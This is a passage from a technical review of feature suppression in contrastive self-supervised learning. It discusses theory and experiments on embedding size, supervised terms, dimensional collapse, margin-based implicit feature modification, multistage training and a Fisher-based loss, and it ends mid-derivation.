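Adding outputs solves the problem when its only cause is a narrow embedding, but in the case Theorem 5.4 describes, no number of outputs is enough. The theorem changes two assumptions. First, there are so many possible backgrounds that every training image almost certainly has its own. For 1,000 images, which form about half a million pairs, this takes far more than half a million backgrounds. Second, the augmentation adds a small random disturbance to the class and subclass features, leaves the background alone, and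 changes the noise less thoroughly than before. Under these conditions the minimum-norm solution again has $Wv_1=0$, however large $p$ is.

The background then identifies each training image perfectly and is the same in all of its views. An encoder that uses only the background can give all views of an image the same embedding and still separate them from every other image. Putting weight on the class feature would add the disturbance to the embeddings and make them differ between views.

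Both assumptions matter, as the noise-free calculation shows if one adds a disturbance to it. Let a feature have variance $m$ across images, and let the augmentation add a disturbance of variance $s$. With unlimited data, an output that reads this feature can lower the loss by at most

$$\left(\frac{m}{m+s}\right)^2 .$$

Encoding a class feature with variance 1 and a disturbance of 0.25 lowers the loss by 0.64. Encoding an undisturbed background feature, even one with a variance of only 0.1, lowers the loss by 1. With one output left, the two encoders therefore no longer have the same loss, and the one that encodes the background has the lower loss. With spare outputs, adding the class feature can still lower the loss by 0.64, unless every training image can already be told apart by its background.

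Theorem 5.4 holds for any disturbance above zero because it concerns the exact minimum of the loss. A very slight disturbance raises the loss by very little, so an encoder whose training stops before that minimum might well keep the class feature.

Xue and colleagues use the theorem to explain why a larger embedding didn't help SimCLR learn the digits that Li and colleagues placed on photographs. The photographs are highly varied, and without colour distortion their colours survive augmentation. In practice, the theorem implies that augmentations should disturb the irrelevant feature, as colour distortion disturbs colour histograms.

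Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion for InfoNCE. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the hidden features of an image into content, which both views share, and style, which the augmentations change. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, training isolates the content. *Content suppresses style* attributes dimensional collapse to the same preference for features that vary little between the two views, which leads InfoNCE to suppress those that vary strongly. In this account, adjusting the temperature can make the encoder treat the two kinds of feature more equally.

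The augmentations determine what counts as content and what counts as style, so "content" can be a shortcut. If cropping is the only augmentation, the colour histogram counts as content, while a dog's outline may count as style.

Augmentations rarely change all the style features equally. In *InfoNCE: Identifying the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025) therefore let each hidden feature vary by a different amount. They introduce a modified loss, AnInfoNCE, that provably recovers the features in this setting. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it recovered more of the information that ordinary training had lost, but accuracy on later tasks fell, perhaps because a classifier benefits when the encoder discards details such as lighting. In an earlier workshop version, Rusak and colleagues (2024) concluded that contrastive learning extracts only the shortcut features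 that distinguish the positive from the negatives.

### Wider networks on images with random bits

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of embedding size on RandBit, in which both views of an image share added channels of random bits. On MNIST, they trained five-layer convolutional networks with five, ten or 15 bits. Adding bits lowered accuracy on the digits, as Chen, Luo and Li had found. Larger embeddings raised accuracy, except with 15 bits, which Xue and colleagues take as an instance of Theorem 5.4. Fifteen bits allow 32,768 codes for MNIST's 60,000 training images, so the codes come close to identifying each image, though most images share theirs with at least one other.

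They also trained ResNet-18 encoders of different widths, adding two random bits to CIFAR-10 images and one to CIFAR-100 images. The wider the network, the larger its embedding. Linear probes gave these results:

| Width | CIFAR-10, subclasses | CIFAR-10, classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.4% | 86.7% | 11.7% | 23.5% |
| 64 | 72.0% | 96.8% | 34.1% | 52.3% |
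| 128 | 76.7% | 97.7% | 38.5% | 57.4% |

Superclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 more than doubled, but reduced suppression probably explains only a small part of the gain. Widening a ResNet adds channels to every layer, not just the last, and a network of width 4 is a very weak image encoder even on clean images. The comparison doesn't include encoders trained without the random bit, which would show how much accuracy rises with width anyway. A single bit also does little to identify an image. Half of the negatives share the anchor's bit, and in the saturation calculation above, the bit removes at most 0.69 from a loss of 6.93.

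The MNIST experiment is better evidence for the theory because it varies the number of bits as well as the size of the embedding. Extra dimensions helped only when the competing feature left many images indistinguishable.

### Adding a supervised term

Labels can make the encoder keep the class whatever its variance. Xue and colleagues analysed a weighted sum of the two contrastive losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unsupervised}},$$

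where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. Other researchers had already found that such combinations work well in practice.

In the noise-free model, the supervised term rewards only the constant feature and the class, because no other feature is reliably the same in two images of the same class. An output that encodes the class lowers the joint loss by 1, while one that encodes any other varying feature lowers it by $(1-\beta)^2$, or 0.25 when $\beta = 0.5$. An output therefore encodes the class even if the class has the smallest variance. The remaining features all lower the loss equally, so the minimum-norm solution again encodes those with the largest variance. Theorem 6.1 proves that the minimum-norm solution of the joint loss keeps both class and subclass under conditions in which the supervised loss alone drops the subclass and the unsupervised loss alone drops the class. The subclass must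 have a large enough variance to be encoded by one of the remaining outputs.

On MNIST RandBit, adding the supervised term with $\beta=0.5$ raised digit accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. On ordinary CIFAR-100, where the concern is class collapse, a joint loss with $\beta=0.8$ raised accuracy on the 100 classes from 26.1% for the supervised loss to 41.4%. CIFAR-100 RandBit allows a comparison of all three losses:

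| Loss | 100 classes | 20 superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 28.1% | 61.1% |
| Unsupervised | 34.1% | 52.3% |
| Joint, $\beta=0.8$ | 35.7% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in superclass accuracy over unsupervised training comes from using the labels at all, since the supervised loss alone reaches 61.1%. The joint loss adds 2.8 points and avoids the drop on the 100 classes. For MNIST RandBit, Xue and colleagues give no figure for the supervised loss alone, so it isn't clear whether the unsupervised term contributed anything. The method also requires someone to label images with the feature that the encoder would otherwise lose, and self-supervised learning is meant to avoid labeling.

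### Low rank from strong augmentation and from depth

Jing and colleagues' account of dimensional collapse concerns training itself and uses InfoNCE, though still with linear networks and without scaling embeddings to length one. For a single layer with weights $W$, very small steps of gradient descent change the weights at the rate

$$\dot W = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1 .$$

Here $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images vary in each direction, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ measures how much two views of the same image vary. Both are weighted by the probabilities that InfoNCE assigns to the negatives. If $X$ stays fixed, the solution is $W(t) = W(0)\,e^{Xt}$. Weights grow in directions where $X$ is positive and shrink towards zero where it is negative. This shrinking is the collapse through strong augmentation mentioned earlier.

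With two layers, collapse can occur even if the augmentations are weak. Jing and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the directions of the two weight matrices line up during training, so that each direction has one strength $\sigma_1$ in the first layer and another, $\sigma_2$, in the second. Once they have lined up, the strengths change at the rates

$$\dot\sigma_1 = a\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \dot\sigma_2 = a\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,$$

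where $a$ is the value of $X$ along that direction. Each layer's growth depends on the other layer's strength, so weak directions grow very slowly and strong ones accelerate.

Suppose that colour has $a=1$ and shape has $a=0.5$, that these values stay constant, and that both features start with an overall strength of 0.01. In a one-layer network, shape has reached 0.07 by the time colour reaches 0.5. In a two-layer network whose layers start out equal, shape has reached only 0.02 when colour reaches 0.5. Depth therefore increases the lead of the faster-growing feature, even when the number of outputs is not limited.

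In real training, $X$ changes, which links this account to saturation. Once colour separates an anchor from most of its negatives, those negatives contribute almost nothing to $\hat\Sigma_0$, and the shape feature grows even more slowly.

The projection head protects the encoder from some of this damage. When Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR without a head, the encoder's output collapsed and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 51.5%, compared with 61.1% with a linear head and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear head. They then replaced the head with a rule that applies the loss to only a fixed part of the encoder's output. This method, DirectCLR, reached 62.7%, so a linear head doesn't need to be trained to be useful. *Content suppresses style* offers a related explanation, proving that a low-rank head can minimise InfoNCE while making the head's output worse for later tasks. Jing and colleagues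 acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear head prevents collapse.

*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) also found collapse in SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reduced it with a variant that spread the embeddings over more directions. On CIFAR-100, the variant nearly doubled the number of dominant directions. This count doesn't show which features the added directions represent.

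### Rare features grow more slowly

In Xue and colleagues' model, a feature that appears in few images has a low variance. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, examined the effect of feature frequency in a nonlinear network trained with InfoNCE. Their encoder is a small transformer with one attention layer followed by one layer of $m$ neurons. Each input is a sequence of parts that contain noise and a few of $d$ possible features. Feature $j$ appears with a frequency proportional to $\epsilon_j$.

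Early in training, a neuron's weight along feature $j$ grows by a factor of at least about

$$1 - \eta\lambda + \epsilon_j\,\frac{\eta\, C\log\log d}{d}$$

at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay and $C$ a constant. Weight decay shrinks all weights equally, while the growth term is proportional to the frequency of the feature. The difference remains at the end of training, when the range that Liao and colleagues prove for a neuron's weight on its main features is proportional to $\epsilon_j/\epsilon_{\max}$, with $\epsilon_{\max}$ the value for the most common feature.

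Imbalance also weakens the guarantee that some neurons specialise in a single feature. Such neurons make the feature easy for a linear probe to read. Their guaranteed share is about $d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$. With 100 features, and ignoring constants, the share is one in 100 if all features are equally common, but one in 100 million if the most common is twice as common as the rarest. These are lower bounds, so the actual share may fall far less steeply as imbalance grows.

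Liao and colleagues analyse a remedy, a form of pruning adapted from earlier work. At each step, the method temporarily switches off the neurons with the smallest weights, which are mostly those that respond to rare features. This raises the loss on inputs with rare features, so those inputs have more influence on the gradient. The gradient then updates all the neurons, including those switched off. They prove that this can bring the weights on the rarest feature up to the same order of magnitude as the weights on the other features.

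On a version of CIFAR-100 where the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, pruning raised linear-probe accuracy from 47.1% to 54.9%. It also narrowed the accuracy gap between the most common fifth of classes and the rarest fifth from 7.1 to 4.4 points. On CIFAR-10 with the same imbalance, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 81.3%, but the gap narrowed only from 5.7 to 5.6 points. Pruning helped common and rare classes about equally on CIFAR-10, so the gain can't come only from better learning of rare features.

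Frequency can explain why an encoder represents an unusual object poorly, but not why it neglects shape in favour of colour, since nearly every photograph of an object shows both.

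## Implicit feature modification

Lowering the temperature or choosing harder negatives makes an encoder learn shape at the expense of colour. Robinson and colleagues wanted it to learn both, so they proposed implicit feature modification (IFM), which trains the encoder on two versions of the matching task at once. The first is the ordinary task, in which colour remains useful. In the second, an adversarial perturbation of the embeddings first weakens whichever features currently separate the positive from the negatives. MIT CSAIL, where some of the researchers worked, describes the second version as the same task without the information the encoder has already learned.

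### From an adversary to a fixed shift

The adversary treats each anchor separately. It can move the positive's embedding $v^+$ and each negative's embedding $v_i^-$ by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, in any direction, and it chooses the moves that raise InfoNCE the most:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \max_{\lVert\delta^+\rVert\le\varepsilon,\ \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(v,\; v^+ + \delta^+,\; \{v_i^- + \delta_i\}\big).$$

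Adversarial methods usually search for the worst change in many small steps. Here a short argument gives it exactly:

1. The loss depends on the other embeddings only through their similarities to the anchor $v$. It rises when the positive's similarity $s^+$ falls or a negative's similarity $s_i$ rises.
2. Moving an embedding by $\delta$ changes its similarity by $v^\top\delta$. Because $v$ has length one, a move of length $\varepsilon$ changes the similarity by at most $\varepsilon$, and a move straight along $v$ achieves this.
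3. The adversary therefore replaces $v^+$ with $v^+ - \varepsilon v$ and each $v_i^-$ with $v_i^- + \varepsilon v$. This lowers $s^+$ by $\varepsilon$ and raises every $s_i$ by $\varepsilon$.

Writing InfoNCE as $\ell = \log\big(1+\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau}\big)$, the altered loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1+\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+ + 2\varepsilon)/\tau}\Big) = \log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau}\Big).$$

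This is InfoNCE with an additive margin of $2\varepsilon$, which is subtracted from the positive's lead in similarity over each negative. Robinson and colleagues allow a different $\varepsilon$ for each embedding but use a single value within each experiment. They train the encoder on the average of the ordinary and altered losses, which takes two extra lines of code and almost no extra computation.

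The moved embeddings no longer have length one. Robinson and colleagues tried scaling them back to length one and, separately, moving the embeddings before the usual scaling. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, both variants came within 0.4 percentage points of the simpler version.

### How the margin restores gradient

In the earlier numerical example, the positive had similarity 0.8 to the anchor and three negatives had 0.2. At temperature 0.1, the loss was about 0.007 and the pull on the positive was 0.07. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adversary changes these similarities to 0.7 and 0.3. The loss rises to about 0.053 and the pull to 0.52. Averaging the two losses gives a pull of 0.30, four times the original.

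Rho, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Through the Lens of Margins*, worked out the effect of a margin on the gradient in general. For IFM, their result means that the altered loss multiplies an anchor's ordinary gradient by

$$\frac{1}{1-\big(1-e^{-2\varepsilon/\tau}\big)\,p^+},$$

where $p^+$ is the ordinary probability of the positive. The factor is close to 1 when the encoder does badly on an anchor and approaches $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ as the anchor saturates.

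Before IFM appeared, *EqCo* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) had added a margin to InfoNCE to reduce the number of negatives that training needs. The formula for $\ell_\varepsilon$ shows that the margin also has the same effect on the loss as including every negative $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. In MoCo, using 256 negatives instead of 65,536 lowered accuracy by 6.1 points without a margin, but by only 0.2 points with a suitable one.

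In the saturation calculation for planted bits, doubling the number of negatives offsets one shared bit. The table applies this rule to a margin of 0.2, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Temperature | Largest increase in gradient, altered loss | Largest increase, average of both losses | Shared bits offset by the altered loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55 times | 28 times | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 times | 4.2 times | 2.9 |
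| 0.2 | 2.7 times | 1.9 times | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 0.6 |

The last column is optimistic because the margin reuses the negatives already in the batch. If none of them shares the anchor's bits, counting them several times doesn't add a negative that does.

### Does a margin remove a feature?

Robinson and colleagues interpret the adversary's move as removing the features that the encoder currently uses. If the embeddings encode mostly colour, moving them along the anchor's direction mostly changes their colour content. To illustrate this, they moved embeddings from a MoCo encoder and looked up the real photograph nearest to each result. When they moved the positive of a car photograph away from the anchor by 0.1, the nearest photograph showed a different car of similar colour and pose. At 0.2 the colour and pose changed, and at 1 the type of vehicle changed too. Negatives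 moved towards the anchor came to resemble it.

These pictures are weak evidence for the interpretation. An embedding that moves towards the anchor will end up near images similar to the anchor whether or not the training loss makes the encoder learn anything new. The encoder also receives only a gradient from shifted similarities, never a photograph without its colour. Rho and colleagues' factor is the same for the positive and every negative, so for a given anchor the altered loss pushes the embeddings in exactly the same directions as the ordinary loss, but more strongly.

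IFM changes the balance between anchors. In the earlier example at temperature 0.1, raising one negative's similarity to 0.7 increased the pull on the positive from 0.07 to 2.72, a factor of 37. Under IFM's average loss, the two pulls are 0.30 and 5.0, a factor of 17. IFM thus gives relatively more weight to anchors that the encoder already separates well, while a lower temperature gives them less. This may be why IFM doesn't sacrifice colour for shape, since it continues to train on pairs that colour separates.

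A margin also does not break the tie in Proposition 1. With infinitely many negatives, the 1 inside the logarithm becomes negligible, and the altered loss exceeds the ordinary loss by the constant $2\varepsilon/\tau$. The two losses then have the same minimisers, including encoders that ignore shape. Robinson and colleagues' remedy therefore does not change which encoders are optimal in the model they used to explain suppression. Any benefit must come from having a finite number of negatives or from the path that training takes.

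Rho and colleagues tested how much the restored gradient helps by itself. They trained MoCo and SimCLR with the ordinary loss but scaled each anchor's gradient as a margin would, at two strengths. Across four datasets of small photographs, the change in linear-probe accuracy ranged from $-0.3$ to $+0.7$ points. Strengthening only the pull on the positive, which also changes the gradient's direction, raised MoCo's accuracy on TinyImageNet from 42.1% to 48.3% but barely helped SimCLR. These tests measured overall object accuracy, so they could have missed the recovery of a suppressed feature.

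Robinson and colleagues found that training on the altered loss alone did about as well as ordinary training, averaging 76.0% against 75.9% over eight runs. Training on the average of the two losses did better, and they suggest that the encoder learns different features from each loss. The gradient analysis allows a simpler explanation. Averaging gives saturated anchors a weight between those of the two losses, and an intermediate weight may work best. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't reveal which features the adversary removes.

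### Results on images with known features

Robinson and colleagues tested IFM directly on Trifeature, a dataset in which colour, shape and texture vary independently. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and three runs for each setting. IFM improved linear-probe accuracy on all three features at every temperature. On STL-digits, where copies of a digit cover a photograph, IFM improved object recognition only slightly but did not harm digit recognition.

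Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, tested IFM independently while developing a method of their own. They chose the best of three temperatures for SimCLR and for IFM. Besides Trifeature, they used CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, which they resampled to make three attributes independent. They also used CIFAR-MNIST, which adds a handwritten digit to each CIFAR-10 photograph as a fourth channel:

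| Feature | SimCLR | With IFM |
|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 81% | 99% |
| Trifeature, texture | 99% | 99% |
| Trifeature, colour | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA, black hair | 84% | 82% |
| CelebA, smiling | 75% | 70% |
| CelebA, gender | 94% | 93% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, object | 29% | 11% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 98% | 99% |

The Trifeature result holds up, although temperature had a larger effect on that dataset, moving SimCLR's shape accuracy between 44% and 81%. The benefit didn't extend to the other datasets, and on CIFAR-MNIST, object accuracy dropped almost to the 10% expected from guessing.

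The difference probably depends on how precisely the easy features identify an image. In Trifeature, about one negative in 100 shares both colour and texture with the anchor, so shape helps to separate the images even without a margin. A somewhat stronger gradient may then be enough for the model to learn shape. A handwritten digit by itself comes much closer to identifying its image. At temperature 0.1, a margin of 0.2 offsets at most about three shared bits, far fewer than MNIST's 60,000 training digits provide. This doesn't explain why IFM did worse than plain SimCLR.

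IFM also had mixed results on captioned photographs with planted identifiers, which a later section covers. *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2024) found that IFM partly helped a large pretrained model but not a small one trained from scratch.

### Results on photographs and lung scans

On ordinary photographs, the gains from IFM were small but consistent. Robinson and colleagues trained MoCo on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged five runs. Accuracy was 80.4% without IFM and 81.1%, 80.9% and 80.7% with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, IFM with the best setting of $\varepsilon$ added 0.5 to 1.3 points.

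IFM also beat AdCo, a method that trains a set of artificial negatives to raise the loss, by about two points on ImageNet100. However, the researchers had tuned the shared training settings on MoCo. This tuning raised MoCo's accuracy from 71.8% to about 80.4%, a far larger gain than IFM produced. With each method's default settings, AdCo reached 72.4%, slightly more than MoCo.

The largest gain outside Trifeature came from COPDGene, a study of chronic lung disease with CT scans of 9,180 people. Robinson and colleagues added IFM to a version of MoCo designed for such scans and used the embeddings to predict five medical outcomes. For two breathing measures, the table gives $R^2$, the share of variation between patients that the predictions explain. The other rows give accuracy in grading disease or symptoms:

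| Outcome | Ordinary loss | Altered loss only, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | IFM, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | IFM, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air breathed out in one second | 0.566 | 0.591 | 0.615 | 0.583 |
| Second breathing measure | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Centrilobular emphysema, within one grade | 81.8% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| Paraseptal emphysema | 55.7% | 55.6% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
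| Breathlessness | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The gains on the two breathing measures are several times the standard deviation across the five test splits. The altered loss alone accounts for half the improvement on the measure of how much air a patient can breathe out in one second. Most differences on the remaining outcomes are within the noise, and the setting that helped most on the breathing measures made one emphysema score worse. Robinson and colleagues report improvements on every outcome, but only by choosing the best of four values of $\varepsilon$ separately for each.

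The results at $\varepsilon = 1$ are also easier to explain by a persistent gradient than by the selective removal of a shortcut. At this setting the margin is 2, which covers the whole range of similarities from $-1$ to 1, so even a perfectly matched positive can never score above a negative in the altered loss. The adversary reduces a positive that coincides with its anchor to zero, which removes every feature at once. Yet predictions of both breathing measures were better than with ordinary training.

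### Changing pixels instead of embeddings

Other adversarial methods, like the lens of Minderer and colleagues, change the image itself. Robinson and colleagues compared IFM with ACL, which searches for small pixel changes that raise the contrastive loss. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ACL improved accuracy on test images that an attacker had altered but lowered it on clean ones. It also needed twice the memory and took six times as long per pass through the data. IFM improved accuracy on clean images without extra memory or time. The researchers don't recommend IFM for defending against pixel attacks or for removing pixel-level shortcuts, such as colour fringes, because it acts only on embeddings.

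They also examined which features IFM strengthens. For each labelled photograph, they picked a random false label and changed the pixels slightly until a linear classifier on the encoder predicted it. The classifier might label a dog as a lorry, for example, though a person would still see a dog. They built two training sets from the altered images. The first kept the true labels, so a classifier had to use robust features, which survive small pixel changes. The second used the false labels, which could be predicted only from fragile pixel patterns.

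Robinson and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on each set and tested them on unaltered photographs. IFM's encoders did better than SimCLR's with the true labels and about the same with the false labels, averaging 55.5% to SimCLR's 56.7%. IFM thus seems to improve the representation of robust features without weakening that of fragile ones. But robust features can still be shortcuts, such as a photograph's overall colour, which survives small pixel changes. The comparison is also imperfect because the researchers altered the images separately for each encoder, so the two methods had different training sets.

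### Margins in later work

Researchers have continued adding margins to contrastive losses, mostly to separate embeddings more clearly rather than to recover suppressed features. Rho and colleagues found that margins raised linear-probe accuracy by 0.1 to 0.9 points on the dataset used for training, but often lowered it on a different dataset. For example, adding a margin reduced the CIFAR-100 accuracy of a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10 from 48.8% to 47.0%.

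Wider separation is more directly useful in speaker verification, where a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. *Experimenting with Additive Margins for Contrastive Self-Supervised Speaker Verification* (2023) introduced margins into SimCLR for this task. *Additive Margin in Contrastive Self-Supervised Frameworks to Learn Discriminative Speaker Representations* (2024) reports an equal error rate of 7.85%, compared with 8.28% for an earlier SimCLR system. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The newer system also used more positives and negatives, so the margin isn't responsible for the whole difference.

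Better separation doesn't guarantee more useful features. *eMargin* (Shamba, Bach and Taylor, 2025) trained encoders on time series such as heart recordings, using a margin that depends on how much consecutive moments differ. On the heart recordings, its embeddings formed tighter and better-separated clusters than those of eight other methods, but a linear probe on them reached only 62.4%, compared with 65.5% for an untrained encoder and 77.7% for the best competitor. This margin reshapes similarities more drastically than IFM's constant shift. The comparison also omits plain InfoNCE, so it doesn't isolate the margin's effect.

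*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) addresses strong biases in training data. Its main loss uses labels and sets a minimum margin between positives and negatives. Because losses like InfoNCE can still fail when biases are strong, the method adds a separate term that makes the distribution of distances between embeddings the same for examples that follow the bias and examples that contradict it. This term requires knowing what the bias is.

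## Training in stages and a Fisher criterion

A margin strengthens the gradient but doesn't change the negatives, so the encoder can still reject them by colour. *Learning the Unlearned*, by Zhang and colleagues, tests IFM and also proposes choosing different negatives. Their method, multistage contrastive learning, trains several encoders in turn and gives each one negatives that resemble the anchor in the features that earlier encoders learned.

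### Negatives from the anchor's own cluster

Suppose the first encoder has learned mainly colour. Its embeddings of red images lie close together, so a clustering algorithm will put them in one group without anyone having to know that colour is what they share. If a second encoder then sees only red negatives for a red anchor, colour no longer helps it, and it has to use texture or shape. The full procedure is:

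1. Train an encoder $f_0$ with ordinary InfoNCE and compute the embedding of every training image.
2. Sort the embeddings into $K$ clusters with K-means, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of $K$ centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
3. Give each image a label that lists its clusters from all the stages so far.
4. Train a new encoder with the same loss, using only negatives that have the anchor's label. In practice, a program fills each batch from a single group of images and cycles through the groups.
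5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $N$ encoders, then join their outputs into one long embedding, $[f_0(x), \dots, f_{N-1}(x)]$.

The joining step preserves the earlier features. The second encoder may discard colour, as Proposition 2 predicts, but $f_0$ is unchanged and still supplies colour.

Each group must hold enough images to fill a batch, so Zhang and colleagues require $K^N \le M/b$ for $M$ images and batches of $b$. With five clusters and three stages, there are 125 groups, and batches of 256 require at least 32,000 images.

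The same limit restricts which shortcuts the method can neutralise. Splitting a dataset into $K^N$ groups can make at most $\log_2 K^N$ bits equal within each group. For MNIST's 60,000 images and batches of 256, that is just under eight bits, about half the 15 random bits in the hardest version of RandBit described earlier. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method on random bits.

### Results on planted features

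They did try it on Trifeature, CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, with three stages of 200 epochs and five clusters. The table compares linear-probe accuracy with that of SimCLR and two other remedies. One varies the temperature during training, and the other, the feature dropout of Tamkin and colleagues, alters images to hide the features in use:

| Feature | SimCLR | Varying temperature | Feature dropout | Multistage |
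|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 81% | 93% | 75% | 100% |
| Trifeature, texture | 99% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| Trifeature, colour | 100% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| CelebA, black hair | 84% | 62% | 81% | 85% |
| CelebA, smiling | 75% | 65% | 89% | 79% |
| CelebA, gender | 94% | 87% | 94% | 95% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, object | 29% | 9% | 78% | 87% |
| CIFAR-MNIST, digit | 98% | 99% | 86% | 99% |

Feature dropout also recovered the objects in CIFAR-MNIST, but it lost accuracy on the digits and on every feature in Trifeature, whereas multistage training kept everything SimCLR had learned.

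The comparison gives multistage training one advantage, because its probe uses three encoders instead of one. It also lacks the natural control, which is three ordinary SimCLR encoders joined together. This hardly matters for CIFAR-MNIST. At temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, SimCLR identified the object 10% of the time, the same as guessing, while multistage training reached 87%. Joining three encoders that all ignore the object would not produce that improvement.

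The missing control matters more on ordinary photographs. The accuracy of a ResNet-34 trained with SimCLR on ImageNet rose from 45.6% to 47.7% with a second stage and to 48.2% with a third. Most of the gain from LooC came from using several ordinary heads, and much of this gain may likewise come from using extra encoders. On CelebA, lowering the temperature helped more than adding stages. At temperature 0.5, the stages raised accuracy on black hair from 57% to 69%, while SimCLR alone reached 84% at temperature 0.1.

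In a longer run on CIFAR-MNIST, with seven stages and only two clusters per stage, each new encoder through stage four still learned the digit and ignored the object. At stage five the encoder switched abruptly to the object and did worse on the digit. By then there were at most 32 groups, which can equalise at most five bits of information within each group, whereas a handwritten digit can carry nearly 16. So the switch came long before the digits within a group had become identical. Perhaps the remaining differences between them were fine details of the handwriting, which are harder to learn than the object.

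Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each stage needs a fresh encoder. On Trifeature at temperature 0.5, they started each stage from the previous stage's weights. Shape accuracy ended at 42%, compared with 75% for fresh encoders and 44% for plain SimCLR. The loss and the rule for choosing negatives were the same in both versions, so the starting weights caused the gap, either directly or through the clusters they led to. This is evidence that suppression depends on the path of optimisation as well as the loss.

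### Stages for image-text models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained with the InfoNCE loss to match photographs with their captions. It often confuses images that differ in only one visible way, such as whether a rabbit faces left or right. The MMVP benchmark contains such pairs for nine kinds of difference and tests whether the model can match each image with the right description.

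Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP in three further stages on Conceptual 12M, a large set of captioned images. Every stage started from the original weights, and they trained only the last six blocks of the image encoder. The average score rose from 20.0% to 32.6%. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, which implies 15 pairs for each kind of difference, or 135 in total, and a rise from 27 correct pairs to 44. The number of correct pairs rose from six to 12 for colour and appearance but fell from four to one for orientation and direction.

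The first new stage alone got 40 pairs right, so most of the improvement came before any joining. Some of it may come from the extra training data, but there was no comparison with ordinary fine-tuning on the same captions to test this.

That comparison appears in a follow-up, for a different set of captions. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP-MoE*, put the stages into a single network. The stages share all layers except the feed-forward ones, and a small router picks two of four versions of those layers, called experts, for each piece of the input. The table gives results after training on 1.2 million detailed captions. The retrieval columns show how often the model's first choice was correct:

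| Model | COCO, find the caption | COCO, find the image | Flickr30k, find the caption | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.1% | 35.4% | 48.5% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.3% | 44.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Two experts, no staged training | 62.6% | 43.4% | 56.4% | 75.4% |
| CLIP-MoE | 65.0% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 74.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about four fifths of the gain on COCO but only a sixth of the gain on Flickr30k, and it badly damages object classification on ImageNet. Keeping the original layers as one expert prevents that damage even without staged training. Staged training then adds 2.4 to 4.1 points on retrieval, though part of this may come from having four experts rather than two.

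When a model is trained from scratch in stages, using three encoders triples the computation needed both to train it and to embed an image. For CLIP, whose stages share their frozen layers, embedding an image takes 75% more computation, and the fine-tuning took about 3% of the original training computation. Averaging the weights of the four CLIP models into one avoids the extra computation for embedding, and the averaged model still got 40 MMVP pairs right. CLIP-MoE trained in under two and a half hours on eight GPUs and uses about 1.7 times as many parameters per input as CLIP.

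### Every image as its own class

Multistage training changes the negatives but keeps the InfoNCE loss. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces that loss with one based on Fisher discriminant analysis, a statistical method for finding directions in which classes lie far apart relative to the spread within each class. Each image is treated as a class, with its two views as the members.

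Take a batch of $N$ images with $d$-dimensional embeddings $z_i^{(1)}$ and $z_i^{(2)}$ for the two views of image $i$. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean of those two and $\mu$ the mean over the batch. The within-image and between-image scatter matrices are

$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big(z_i^{(1)}-z_i^{(2)}\big)\big(z_i^{(1)}-z_i^{(2)}\big)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\mu_i-\mu)(\mu_i-\mu)^\top,$$

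and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log J, \qquad J = \operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\big).$$

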